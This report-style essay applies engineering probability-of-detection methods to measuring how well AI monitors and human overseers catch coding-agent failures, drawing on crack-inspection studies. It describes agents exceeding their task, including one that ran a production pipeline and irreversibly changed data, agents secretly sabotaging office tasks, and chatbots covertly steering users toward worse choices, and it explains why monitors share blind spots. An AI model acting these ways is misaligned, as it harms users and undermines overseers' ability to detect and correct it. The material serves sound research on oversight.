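*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026) is the closest thing to a signal-response test of AI monitors. It comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Sixteen models scored 2,904 trajectories of coding agents for severity, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible). An AI editor had inserted failures into real coding sessions from three data sets. The failures were of five types: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions, and a broad class of safety and security problems.

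Apollo set the true severity of each trajectory by having several models score and review it in several stages. The models were told about the inserted failure. Apollo's staff agreed with the result in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand.

Among single models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was best at ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between its scores and the reference (1 would be a perfect ordering). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error of any single model, at 0.90 points. Combining GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the error to 0.82, but Apollo chose that combination using the same data, which makes the result look better than it should. Combining models also produces fractional scores, which allow finer thresholds.

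Scores for individual cases varied much more than these averages suggest. One agent was told only to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a whole production pipeline and changed data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8, and the models Apollo quotes scored it from 2 to 7. Another case involved a website token that was public by design. Its reference severity was 2, and scores ranged from 1 to 8. A threshold of 6 would therefore flag different cases depending on the model.

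Apollo reported correlations and average errors, not POD, but its data contain far more than 40 pairs of â and a, enough for a separate ordinal fit for each model and failure type. The published figures allow a rough estimate. If GPT-5.5's errors were normal and unbiased, an average absolute error of 0.90 would mean a standard deviation of about 1.1. For the rule "flag 7 or more", a90 would be about 8, and the monitor would catch a failure of severity 7 only two times in three. Apollo found that even the stricter GPT models score at or below the reference on average, so the true a90 is probably somewhat higher.

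A rank correlation can't detect a uniform shift in scores. If every score drops by two points, the correlation stays the same, while the POD at a fixed threshold falls sharply. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) gives a mild example, in which removing the severity rubric from the prompt raised the average error by 0.084 points but changed the rank correlation by only 0.003, well within the noise. So somebody has to refit the curve after any change to the prompt. The same experiments support fitting a separate curve for each failure type, because the average error across three models ranged from 0.62 for deletions to 1.36 for safety and security problems.

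Several things stand between these data and a certificate:

- Apollo inserted failures to build the trajectories and gives no separate results for untouched sessions, so there is no noise distribution from which to set a threshold.
- Each model knew which type of failure to look for. A deployed monitor often does not.
- Only 45 trajectories had severity 10, so the top of the curve rests on little.
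- The "true" sizes come from language models. Random errors in size flatten the fitted line. Shared errors are worse, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the reference looks more precise than it is.

Shared errors are a real possibility. Apollo found that errors correlate at up to 0.78 among Anthropic's models and at 0.76 between two GPT models.

### When the monitor keeps reading

So far the monitor has scored each failure once, but many monitors read an agent's work repeatedly as it progresses. If each reading had an independent 50% chance of catching a failure, ten readings would catch 99.9% of failures.

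Repeated readings are not independent, because whatever makes a failure hard to notice in one reading, such as a plausible cover story, is usually still there in the next. Apollo saw the same thing when it ran one model repeatedly on the same trajectory. Averaging the scores cancelled the model's noise but left its bias.

In the invented example, suppose the scatter of 1.5 has two parts: one that is fixed for each failure, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and one that varies from reading to reading, with a standard deviation of 0.9. (The squares add up, since 1.44 + 0.81 = 2.25, which is 1.5 squared.) Ten readings then have an 85% chance of flagging a failure of size 5 at least once, compared with 99.9% if the readings were independent. If the scatter in harmless runs divides the same way, taking ten readings instead of one raises the chance of a false alarm from 1% to about 5% per run.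 This is still better than a single reading at a threshold of 4, which has about the same false-alarm rate but catches only 75% of such failures. But if all the scatter were fixed for each failure, ten readings would detect no more than one. The Department of Defense lists "Repeated inspections improve POD" as a common misconception.

Xia and colleagues faced this problem with sensors fixed permanently to aircraft structures, which keep taking readings as a crack grows. The standard â-versus-a fit would treat 50 readings of one crack as readings of 50 separate cracks. They offer two ways to avoid this.

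The simple method uses only each crack's length at the first reading above the threshold. It fits a distribution to these lengths, and the probability of detection (POD) at a given length is the share of that distribution below it. For 13 cracks monitored by piezoelectric sensors, which send ultrasonic waves through the metal, the lengths ranged from 4.35 to 6.50 mm, with a mean of 5.43 mm and a standard deviation of 0.68 mm. The length at which POD reaches 90% is therefore a90 = 5.43 + 1.28 × 0.68 ≈ 6.3 mm.

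The other method, the random-parameter model, uses the readings themselves. It gives each crack its own line and estimates how the lines' b0 and b1 vary across the population of cracks. POD is then the chance that a new crack, with a line drawn from that population, gives a signal above the threshold.

| Sensor | Cracks | First detection: a90 (a90/95) | Random-parameter: a90 (a90/95) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
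| Piezoelectric | 13 | 6.3 mm (6.9) | 5.9 mm (6.6) |
| Carbon nanotube | 19 | 1.4 mm (1.7) | 1.2 mm (1.4) |
| Vacuum | 10 | 2.3 mm (3.0) | 2.2 mm (2.4) |

The first-detection figures assume a normal distribution. They are larger partly because a crack keeps growing between the moment it becomes detectable and the next reading, a delay that would also occur in real use. With so few cracks, the choice of distribution matters. For the nanotube sensors, four distributions that all agreed with the data gave a90/95 values from 1.6 to 2.5 mm. The random-parameter model makes better use of scarce data but has more settings that can be disputed, and Xia and colleagues concede that this makes its results hard to defend.

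For an AI monitor, I would start by measuring first detection. Say an agent copies customer records out of a database a few at a time. The testers run 30 such failures, each with a different method and cover story, and note how many records the agent had copied when the monitor first flagged the run. Runs that end without a flag have to stay in the analysis as censored cases ("more than the final count"), because dropping them would remove the failures that the monitor is worst at detecting. This method does not suit one-step failures, such as wiping a disk. For those, the whole run counts as one case, and a flag counts as a hit only if it comes in time to be useful.

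### The human gives no score

A user's approval decision is only a yes or a no. To compare the monitor with that person, testers have to convert the monitor's scores into hits and misses, which loses most of the scores' extra precision. The size of the trial then depends mainly on how many cases testers need to measure the person's performance.

The scores remain useful for making the comparison fair, because testers can measure the reviewers' false-alarm rate and then set the monitor's threshold so that its rate is the same. If the reviewers flag 5% of harmless cases, the invented monitor's threshold is 4, which gives an a90 of 6.2. If they flag 1%, the threshold is 5 and the a90 is 7.4.

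Testers could also ask the reviewers to rate how suspicious each case looks from 1 to 5, and fit an ordinal model with separate cut-offs for the reviewers and the monitor. This recovers some of the lost information. But a reviewer who has to rate every case will probably read it more carefully than a user answering the two-hundredth prompt of the day, so the ratings may describe a better overseer than the one the monitor would replace.

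## How reliable are human inspectors?

Engineers have been measuring how reliable human inspectors are for about fifty years, and a crash prompted much of the early work. In December 1969, a US Air Force F-111 lost its left wing during a practice bombing run, killing both crew members. A steel fitting had broken at a one-inch crack that inspectors had missed repeatedly during manufacture. By 1975, Air Force rules specified how large a crack designers had to assume in each critical part. A manufacturer who wanted to assume a smaller crack had to show, with 95% confidence, that inspectors would find one of that size 90% of the time.

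### Have Cracks, Will Travel

The Air Force then tested how well its own inspectors found cracks in ordinary working conditions, in a study that became known as "Have Cracks, Will Travel". Staff from the aircraft maker Lockheed took pieces of fatigue-damaged aircraft to 5 repair depots and 15 air bases, where local inspectors checked them with their usual equipment. The inspectors all heard the same recorded instructions first. Afterwards, the researchers broke up the pieces to find and measure the cracks. Berens and Hovey (1981), in *Evaluation of NDE Reliability Characterization*, count about 22,000 inspections of 174 cracks, with as many as 107 inspectors examining the same crack.

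In results published in 1978, the smallest cracks that inspectors found even half the time were generally up to ten times too large.

One of the curves that Berens and Hovey fitted to the data gives an idea of the problem. It covers eddy-current inspection of a wing section, in which the inspector moves a coil over the metal and watches for disturbances in the currents that the coil induces. With crack length a in millimeters, the curve is

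log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.9 + 1.7·log(a)

Inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting a 5.5 mm crack, but the chance reaches 90% only at 20 mm. AFGROW reports that the Air Force took a half-inch flaw (12.7 mm) as representative of what its depots could find away from holes. On this curve, inspectors would find a half-inch crack 80% of the time. The comparison is rough because the cracks in the wing section started at fastener holes. The slow climb from 50% to 90% is normal for manual work. According to AFGROW's *NDI Methods Summary*, the crack size that people find half the time is typically less than half the size they find 90% of the time.

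A similar survey at two engine depots, finished by 1984, found a smaller shortfall, mainly because the inspectors there worked in more controlled surroundings. Training also seems to matter. The U.S. Air Force's *Nondestructive inspection team strives to increase reliability* describes later eddy-current tests, conducted over three years, in which graduates of the service's inspection school typically did better.

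### Airliners, reactors and bridges

In the 1990s the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had Sandia National Laboratories measure inspection reliability through field experiments. In the best-known of these, Spencer and Schurman (1995) had inspectors at airline maintenance shops use eddy currents to check panels that imitated an airliner's riveted fuselage joints. Detection varied a good deal between shops and between inspectors. But a later experiment showed that people can do well on a narrow task with good equipment. Some eddy-current systems reliably detected cracks as small as 0.040 inches (about 1 mm), with false calls on less than 1% of sound sites.

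The nuclear industry ran trials from the 1970s to the 1990s called the Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC). The organizers sent thick steel blocks with deliberate defects to inspection teams in many countries, then cut the blocks up to see what was inside. In the first round, teams that followed the minimum procedure in the American engineering code missed some large defects, while teams that used more sensitive procedures did much better. In the second round, the defect's characteristics, such as its tilt and the sharpness of its edges, affected detection more than most other factors.

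Bridge inspectors rely mostly on their eyes. In a study for the US highway agency, *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges*, Moore, Phares and colleagues (2001) had 49 state inspectors from 25 states carry out ten inspection tasks on seven bridges. In routine inspections, inspectors rate the condition of each main part of the bridge from 0 to 9. Their ratings of the same part differed by several points, and Moore and colleagues estimated that only 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average. Owners order in-depth inspections specifically to find defects such as cracked welds, but only 3.9% of the weld inspections in the study correctly identified a crack.

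That task was hard, so the figure doesn't mean that bridge inspectors miss 96% of all cracks. *Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking in Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Connor and colleagues, 2020) measured whole POD curves for hands-on inspection. Inspectors found cracks of roughly an inch about half the time, but they reached 90% detection only for cracks several inches long. Individual inspectors varied widely around these averages.

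### Seven inspectors, seven curves

NASA has the clearest published example of differences between inspectors, because Bishop's 1973 study had several inspectors examine the same 420 cracks. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2023), in *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*, give a90/95 for each of the seven inspectors who used X-rays. The figures are crack depths as a percentage of the metal's thickness, with the best modern result first.

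| Inspector | Modern reanalysis | Bishop's analysis (1973) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 59% | 53% | 6 |
| B | 66% | 64% | 2 |
| C | 67% | 66% | 1 |
| D | 70% | 59% | 11 |
| G | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| F | 77% | 60% | 17 |
| E | 79% | 65% | 14 |
| Average | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Size meant to cover 95% of inspectors | 83% | 70% | 13 |

Most NASA programs do not test each inspector. Designers instead assume a crack large enough that nearly all qualified inspectors should find it, and the last row gives that figure. NASA's standard has used 70% for X-rays, but a better statistical analysis of the same data gives 83%. Even 83% may be too optimistic for unetched parts.

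Parker and colleagues know of no failure in about fifty years that resulted from these assumed sizes. This record is better evidence that the spacecraft are safe than that the inspectors are reliable, because such a failure occurs only if a part contains a large crack, the inspector misses it, and the crack then grows to a dangerous size in service.

The reanalysis also changes the ranking, moving Inspector G from second-best in 1973 to third-worst. Seven people are too few for a reliable estimate of what 95% of inspectors can do, and Parker and colleagues now recommend at least ten, chosen to represent the people who will do the work.

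### What two looks at the same crack reveal

We can't tell from these figures whether an inspector missed a crack through carelessness or because hardly anyone could have seen it. To find out, we need several people to inspect the same cracks more than once. Xia, Meeker and colleagues published such an experiment in November 2026, in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*. They generated X-ray images of a weld containing 105 simulated cracks, with zero to three in each image. Five inspectors, two of them inexperienced, looked at all the images twice, about a week apart and in a new random order each time, which gave 1,050 hits and misses.

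These results are not independent, because a crack that one inspector misses is likely to escape the next one too. Xia and colleagues handle this with a random-effects model. It assumes that on each viewing there is some crack depth, Y, that the inspector would only just detect:

Y = μ + crack + inspector + pairing + repeat

Here μ is the typical depth, 33.4 microns (thousandths of a millimeter), and the other terms are random amounts that raise or lower it. The crack term is the same for everyone who inspects that crack, and the inspector term is the same for every crack that person inspects. The pairing term reflects a particular inspector's difficulty with a particular crack, and the repeat term changes from one viewing to the next. The inspector scores a hit if the crack is at least Y deep. Nobody observes Y, but the pattern of agreement among the hits and misses shows how large each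 term tends to be.

Squaring the standard deviations gives each term's share of the total variance.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (microns) | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crack | 14.85 | 91% |
| Inspector | 4.12 | 7% |
| Pairing of crack and inspector | 0.78 | 0.3% |
| Repeat viewing | 2.09 | 2% |

A crack 33.4 microns deep has a 50% chance of being detected. By these estimates, an inspector who looks at it twice will give different answers only about 6% of the time, and two inspectors will disagree about 14% of the time. A second look therefore adds very little. The chance that at least one of two looks finds the crack is 53% with the same inspector and 57% with two inspectors, but it would be 75% if the looks were independent.

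The experiment had only five inspectors, so it can't establish that they hardly matter. The 95% interval for the inspector term is very wide, from 1.64 to 16.05 microns. If the other estimates stay as they are, the inspectors' share of the variance could be anything from about 1% to just over half. The best and worst inspectors differed by enough to matter in practice: the gap between Inspectors 1 and 4 was about 6 microns.

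The 91% also depends on using depth as the measure of size. Two cracks of equal depth can differ in width, and one may lie under a thicker part of the weld, where it produces less contrast. The model counts these differences as variation between cracks. A size measure that predicted visibility better would shrink that share.

The inspectors also had help. A weld image spans more than 6,000 shades of gray, and a crack may differ from its background by about 70. A screen shows only 256 shades at once, so someone has to choose which part of the range to display. The inspectors missed far more cracks when Xia and colleagues let them choose, so the team fixed the settings, repeated the test and left out the early results. The inspectors also used a mask that made them examine each image region by region. Inspectors without these aids would probably do worse.

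### Simulated flaws and real people

Xia and colleagues use a form of model-assisted probability of detection (POD), which replaces some of the physical test pieces with a simulation of the inspection. Making more than a hundred real cracks at random places in a weld would be very expensive, and a change of alloy could mean starting again. With a simulator, the testers can vary the shape, position and tilt of each crack, and they know exactly where it is.

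The simulator has to model the physics accurately. In one comparison, its predictions for X-ray film matched measurements to within about 2% across a range of aluminum thicknesses. In another, it produced a convincing image of an irregular pore copied from a scan of a real casting. These checks support the accuracy of the images but don't establish that people find simulated cracks as often as real ones. The simulated cracks were simple notches, like those in many physical tests, while cracks from years of wear are irregular.

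The simulator does not model the inspectors, so Xia and colleagues still needed five people. They suggest that enough experiments of this kind could eventually produce a model of a standard human observer. Nobody has one for industrial inspection yet, so human performance still has to be measured in trials with people.

### The average hides the bad cases

A probability of detection (POD) curve normally gives the average chance of detection over all flaws of a given size. Berens and Hovey illustrate this with five types of crack, equally common and equally long, which inspectors find 65%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 95% of the time. The POD at that length is the average, 80%, although inspectors find only one of the five types at that rate.

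In the X-ray experiment, the chance of detection varies much more around the average. The estimated a90, the crack depth at which the average chance of detection is 90%, is about 53 microns. At that depth, the chance is above 90% for about 87% of the pairings of crack and inspector, and below 10% for about 7%. Most cracks are nearly certain to be found and a few are nearly certain to be missed, so very few inspections have a chance of detection close to 90%.

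Quantile POD reports the bad cases directly. The analyst works out how the chance of detection varies across flaws, inspectors and conditions, and then reports a low point of that distribution, such as the 5th percentile. In the notation of the model, if s is the standard deviation of the crack, inspector and pairing terms together (15.4 microns) and r is that of the repeat term (2.09), the two curves are

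average POD(a) = Φ((a − μ) / √(s² + r²))

5th-percentile POD(a) = Φ((a − μ − 1.645·s) / r)

At 53 microns, the average probability of detection is 90%, but the 5th percentile is below 1% and doesn't reach 90% until about 61 microns. Koh and Meeker (2019) developed the method for hits and misses in *Quantile POD for nondestructive evaluation with hit–miss data*. Parker and colleagues note that Koh and Meeker tried it on part of the Air Force data, with 98 inspectors and 52 cracks.

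Engineers have disagreed about whether to define POD as an average or a low percentile since the first analysis of those data. Lockheed's analysts used a low percentile in 1978. In 1981, Berens and Hovey replied that the average is correct because it gives the share of cracks that inspectors will find. PNNL, a US national laboratory that studies nuclear inspection, has since warned that averages may be too optimistic for many applications and that a lower quantile is more conservative.

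Both sides have a point, because the average and the low quantile have different uses. The average is the right number for predicting how many cracks of a given size inspectors will miss across a large and varied fleet. The low quantile matters when a bad combination of inspector and crack can repeat, for example when one weak inspector checks every aircraft at a base, or when every wing has a crack in the same awkward spot. An AI monitor is an extreme case of repetition, since thousands of copies share the same blind spots.

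### Rare targets, long shifts and haste

Inspectors probably did better in most of these tests than they would in ordinary work, because they knew there was something to find. Under the Defense Department's minimum of three clean sites for each flawed one, up to a quarter of the test sites have a flaw. In ordinary work, the share may be one in thousands, and people are worse at finding targets when they are rare.

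Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Expert inspectors also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

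Other researchers have questioned whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their previous answer, which suggested that people had fallen into the habit of pressing "no" too quickly. But when Wolfe and colleagues (2007) allowed the same correction with simulated baggage X-rays, the effect persisted. Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003) varied the prevalence of disease in chest images from 2% to 28% and found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. However, they measured how well radiologists separated diseased from healthy cases across all possible thresholds, and rarity seems mainly to change the threshold people use. People who rarely see a target demand more evidence before reporting one, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms.

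Anyone measuring a human baseline therefore has to measure detection and false alarms in the same test, at a realistic prevalence. Giving people short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, worked as a remedy in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments. Airport security services do something related when they show screeners images of fictitious weapons.

Inspectors also miss more during long watches. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, with little change after that. Regular breaks prevented most of the decline, and so did telling people how they were doing.

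The laboratory result doesn't always carry over to professional work. In English breast screening, two readers examine each batch of mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether having the second reader go through the batch in a different order would help, since the two would then not be tired at the same cases. In a trial with about 1.2 million women, the readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with the changed order and 0.87% without it. Either these readers did not tire as Mackworth's subjects did, or changing the order did not help.

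Haste had a larger measured effect, though in a much smaller study. Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The rate of major misses rose from 10% at normal speed to 27% at the faster speed. In the highway bridge inspections, the inspectors' ratings also correlated with how rushed they were, among other factors. Tests often remove this pressure. Parker and colleagues warn that an inspector with no time limit may spend longer on a test piece and find more than they would on the job.

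People also overlook what they are not looking for. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty did not report it. A POD curve for nodules would not have predicted this, because it covers only the kind of flaw inspectors were told to find.

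### Which curve is the human baseline?

A human baseline is a set of curves, one for each inspector under each set of conditions, and it is often worse than the inspectors' employers assumed. NASA's X-ray figures show how much a comparison depends on which baseline is chosen. Suppose that an automated system reads the same X-rays and has an a90/95 of 72% of the thickness. It does better than inspectors E, F and G but worse than the other four. It is slightly worse than the inspectors' average of 70%, and well ahead of the 83% meant to cover nearly all inspectors. Against Bishop's 1973 figures, it would have done worse than all seven inspectors and worse than the 70% in the standard.

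All of those figures come from a test in which every panel had cracks. A fair comparison would test the same people at their normal pace on mostly sound metal, and their curves would probably be even worse. Only direct measurement can show how far any of this applies to people who check AI agents, because reading a transcript differs from reading an X-ray, and the agent may make kinds of mistakes that nobody has told them to expect.

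## How well do people catch failures by AI agents?

People missed most of an AI agent's failures in the few experiments that have tested them directly. Programmers in one laboratory study fixed 39% of the hidden defects in an agent's code, and the testers in Anthropic's trial caught a smaller share of dangerous commands. Far more data exists on how often users approve an agent's requests, but approval rates are little help in estimating how many failures users catch.

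### An approval rate is not a detection rate

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. When the agent presents a plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through the prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but careful users would also approve most prompts, because most of the commands are presumably harmless.

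Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful. In 10,000 prompts there are then 10 harmful ones, and users reject 300 prompts in all. Those 300 could include all 10 or none of them. With prevalence p, detection probability d and false-alarm rate f,

rejection rate = p·d + (1 − p)·f

A user who rejects 3% of prompts has a false-alarm rate of 2.9% if they catch every harmful command and 3.0% if they catch none. The approval rate therefore depends almost entirely on how users treat harmless prompts. A perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of prompts, more than real users do.

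A rejection also doesn't mean that the user saw a danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. Their reasons included that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users who reject a plan probably often just want a different one, so the 39% is better evidence that users read plans than that they would catch a harmful one.

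The approval rate also leaves out actions that the user is never prompted about. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. If harmful actions are as common in sessions that skip prompts as in other sessions, even a user who judged every prompt correctly would catch only about 75% of them.

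In the survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages for developers in general could be quite different.

Comparisons between respondents are probably more reliable. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agent writes, 61% often approve some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who review code carefully evidently don't always take the same care when approving actions, so testing people on one of these tasks can't provide the human baseline for the other.

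Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more without close review, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line lists of code changes) were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands.

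### Defects that pass the checks

Researchers have to plant failures to measure how many people catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant had two rounds of three short tasks. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function and an automatic check passed or failed it. Every round had one correct function, one with a defect that made it fail the check, and one with a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but still passed. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

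Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. If the 71 results were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 29% to 51%. Participants may have noticed somewhat more defects than they fixed. The share fixed depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average over these six tasks is a poor guide to the rate on another task.

The participants mostly didn't realize when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. A company therefore can't count on catching these misses by having reviewers escalate the cases they are unsure about.

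Time spent distinguished the two outcomes much better. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that slower reviewing would catch more defects, because repairing a defect also takes time. But participants rated themselves as more thorough than usual on the tasks where they succeeded, which suggests that extra checking played some part.

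People who read a finished transcript may do poorly even without time pressure. *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues) is a benchmark of agents that secretly sabotage office tasks. Human reviewers, who took an average of 103 minutes per transcript, ranked a harmful transcript as more suspicious than a harmless one 65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Three AI monitors did so 72% to 86% of the time on the same 32 transcripts.

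### Following the agent's lead

A human overseer usually gets the agent's account of its work first. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), summarized in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), reports a randomized trial of how much this matters. Fifty professional analysts estimated the benefit of a farm advice program with the help of Claude Code, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

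The work involved four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had to argue honestly and couldn't falsify data, and the analysts didn't know it had an assigned side.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press report on the trial, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

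The agent steered the final recommendation mainly through the steps that led to it. Its direct effect on the recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But the four coin flips on method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

These results don't measure how often people miss failures, because both options were reasonable and there was no failure to catch. Deferring to a capable assistant on such a choice may even be sensible, particularly for these analysts, who knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject. The agent was also instructed to pick a side, though it would still favor one in ordinary use. KIberblick reports that an agent without instructions made the same five choices in 91% of runs, so its usual choices could spread to everyone who works with it.

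People also follow an AI toward options that are plainly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted chatbots about everyday decisions, each with one best option and three inferior ones. Chatbots secretly instructed to promote an inferior option shifted preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions. At least three-quarters of participants still called these chatbots helpful.

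A test of human overseers should show them whatever they would see at work, including the agent's own explanation of what it did. Reviewers who see only the agent's actions might catch more failures than they would on the job. The experts who decide which test cases contain a failure should form their view before reading the agent's explanation.

### People and AI together

A company might hope to avoid choosing between a person and a monitor by using both. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a meta-analysis of human-AI combinations that AI agents update as new experiments appear. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers on people working with generative AI on many kinds of tasks. It expresses differences in units of standard deviation so that it can average results from different tasks.

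People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone. Part of this shortfall is probably an artifact, because the higher of those two scores may have been slightly inflated by luck.

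Both results can hold for a monitor, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the monitor alone catches 80% of failures and the person alone catches 40%. The person then reviews every case alongside the monitor's opinion and makes the final decision. If the person dismisses one in five of the monitor's correct flags and finds a quarter of the failures it missed, together they catch 64% + 5% = 69%, which is much better than the person alone but worse than the monitor alone. If either of them could block an action, they would catch 85%, but they would also produce both sets of false alarms.

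Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. For coding agents, that might mean leaving individual commands to the monitor and plans to the user, since users at least seem to read plans. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory, and results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular use. People checked only 30 papers at each stage, so their AI agents may also have misread some papers without anyone noticing. The overall pattern still matches the three researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which used almost entirely different studies and mostly older kinds of AI.

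### Would people do better in their own jobs?

People in oversight experiments typically work on code they have never seen, lose nothing if it fails, and face only one or two hidden failures each. Some of these conditions make people look worse at catching failures than they are, and others make them look better.

People catch fewer failures when the code is unfamiliar, which lowers the rates measured in experiments. In the experiment with silent defects, the share fixed rose from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring test with an agent. Participants who delegated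 more work completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often worked more slowly so they could check the agent's work. An engineer reviewing a familiar system should therefore catch more failures than the participants in these experiments did. That advantage may shrink, because engineers whose agents write most of the code also end up reviewing unfamiliar code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% already found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written.

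People probably also catch a smaller share of failures when the stakes are low, though the evidence is mixed. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, regular AI users said they check important work more closely. Yet the 65 surveyed developers who work on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action.

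Laboratory conditions mostly raise the rate at which people catch failures. Participants knew that researchers were watching, and in the silent-defect experiment they wore eye-tracking glasses. They only had to check a single function against a complete list of requirements, while 55% of the surveyed developers have trouble reviewing large changes or changes across several files. Two-thirds of the tasks also contained a defect, and people generally miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare.

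Testing each person on only one failure, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers, gives a lower catch rate than a longer test because nobody can learn from a miss. In the silent-defect experiment, participants saw their results after the first round, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. But the benefit of a warning may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though 11 tasks is a very small sample. If the pattern holds, an overseer who goes weeks between failures is nearly always in the same position as someone seeing their first, so the single-failure test is more realistic.

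When each person sees only one failure, a 39% catch rate could mean that everyone catches 39% of failures or that 39% of people catch them all. The silent-defect experiment gave nearly everyone two chances. By the published counts, 6 people fixed both defects, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. If everyone had a 39% chance of fixing each defect, the expected numbers would be about 5, 17 and 13. These results show no sign of a group of reliable overseers whom a company could pick out, but two defects per person could easily be too few to reveal such a group.

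The laboratory rates of catching failures are probably too high for a user who approves commands in the middle of other work, since real failures are rarer and nobody is watching the user. They are probably too low for an engineer who knows the system and sets aside an hour to review a change. None of these experiments tested such an engineer, who is the hardest human overseer for a monitor to match.

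## What counts as the size of an AI failure, and how are test cases made?

The silent-defect experiment showed that a catch rate depends heavily on which failures the researchers chose. Engineers handle this for cracks by plotting detection against crack length. To do the same for AI agents, testers need a property of failures to use in place of length.

Length is a useful measure of a crack's size for three reasons. An engineer can measure it without relying on an inspector, for example by breaking the part open afterwards. Inspectors usually find long cracks more often than short ones. And length largely determines how soon the part will break, so a designer can use an inspection's a90 to help judge safety. No known property of AI failures has all three advantages.

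| Candidate for size | Can testers measure it without the overseer? | Does detection rise with it? | Does it govern the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of harm | Partly, with judgment | Not reliably | Yes |
| Length or share of the record | Often | The direction varies | No |
| Expert time needed to find it | No | It falls for people, by construction | No |
| Strength of evidence in the record | Partly, with mechanical checks | Yes | No |

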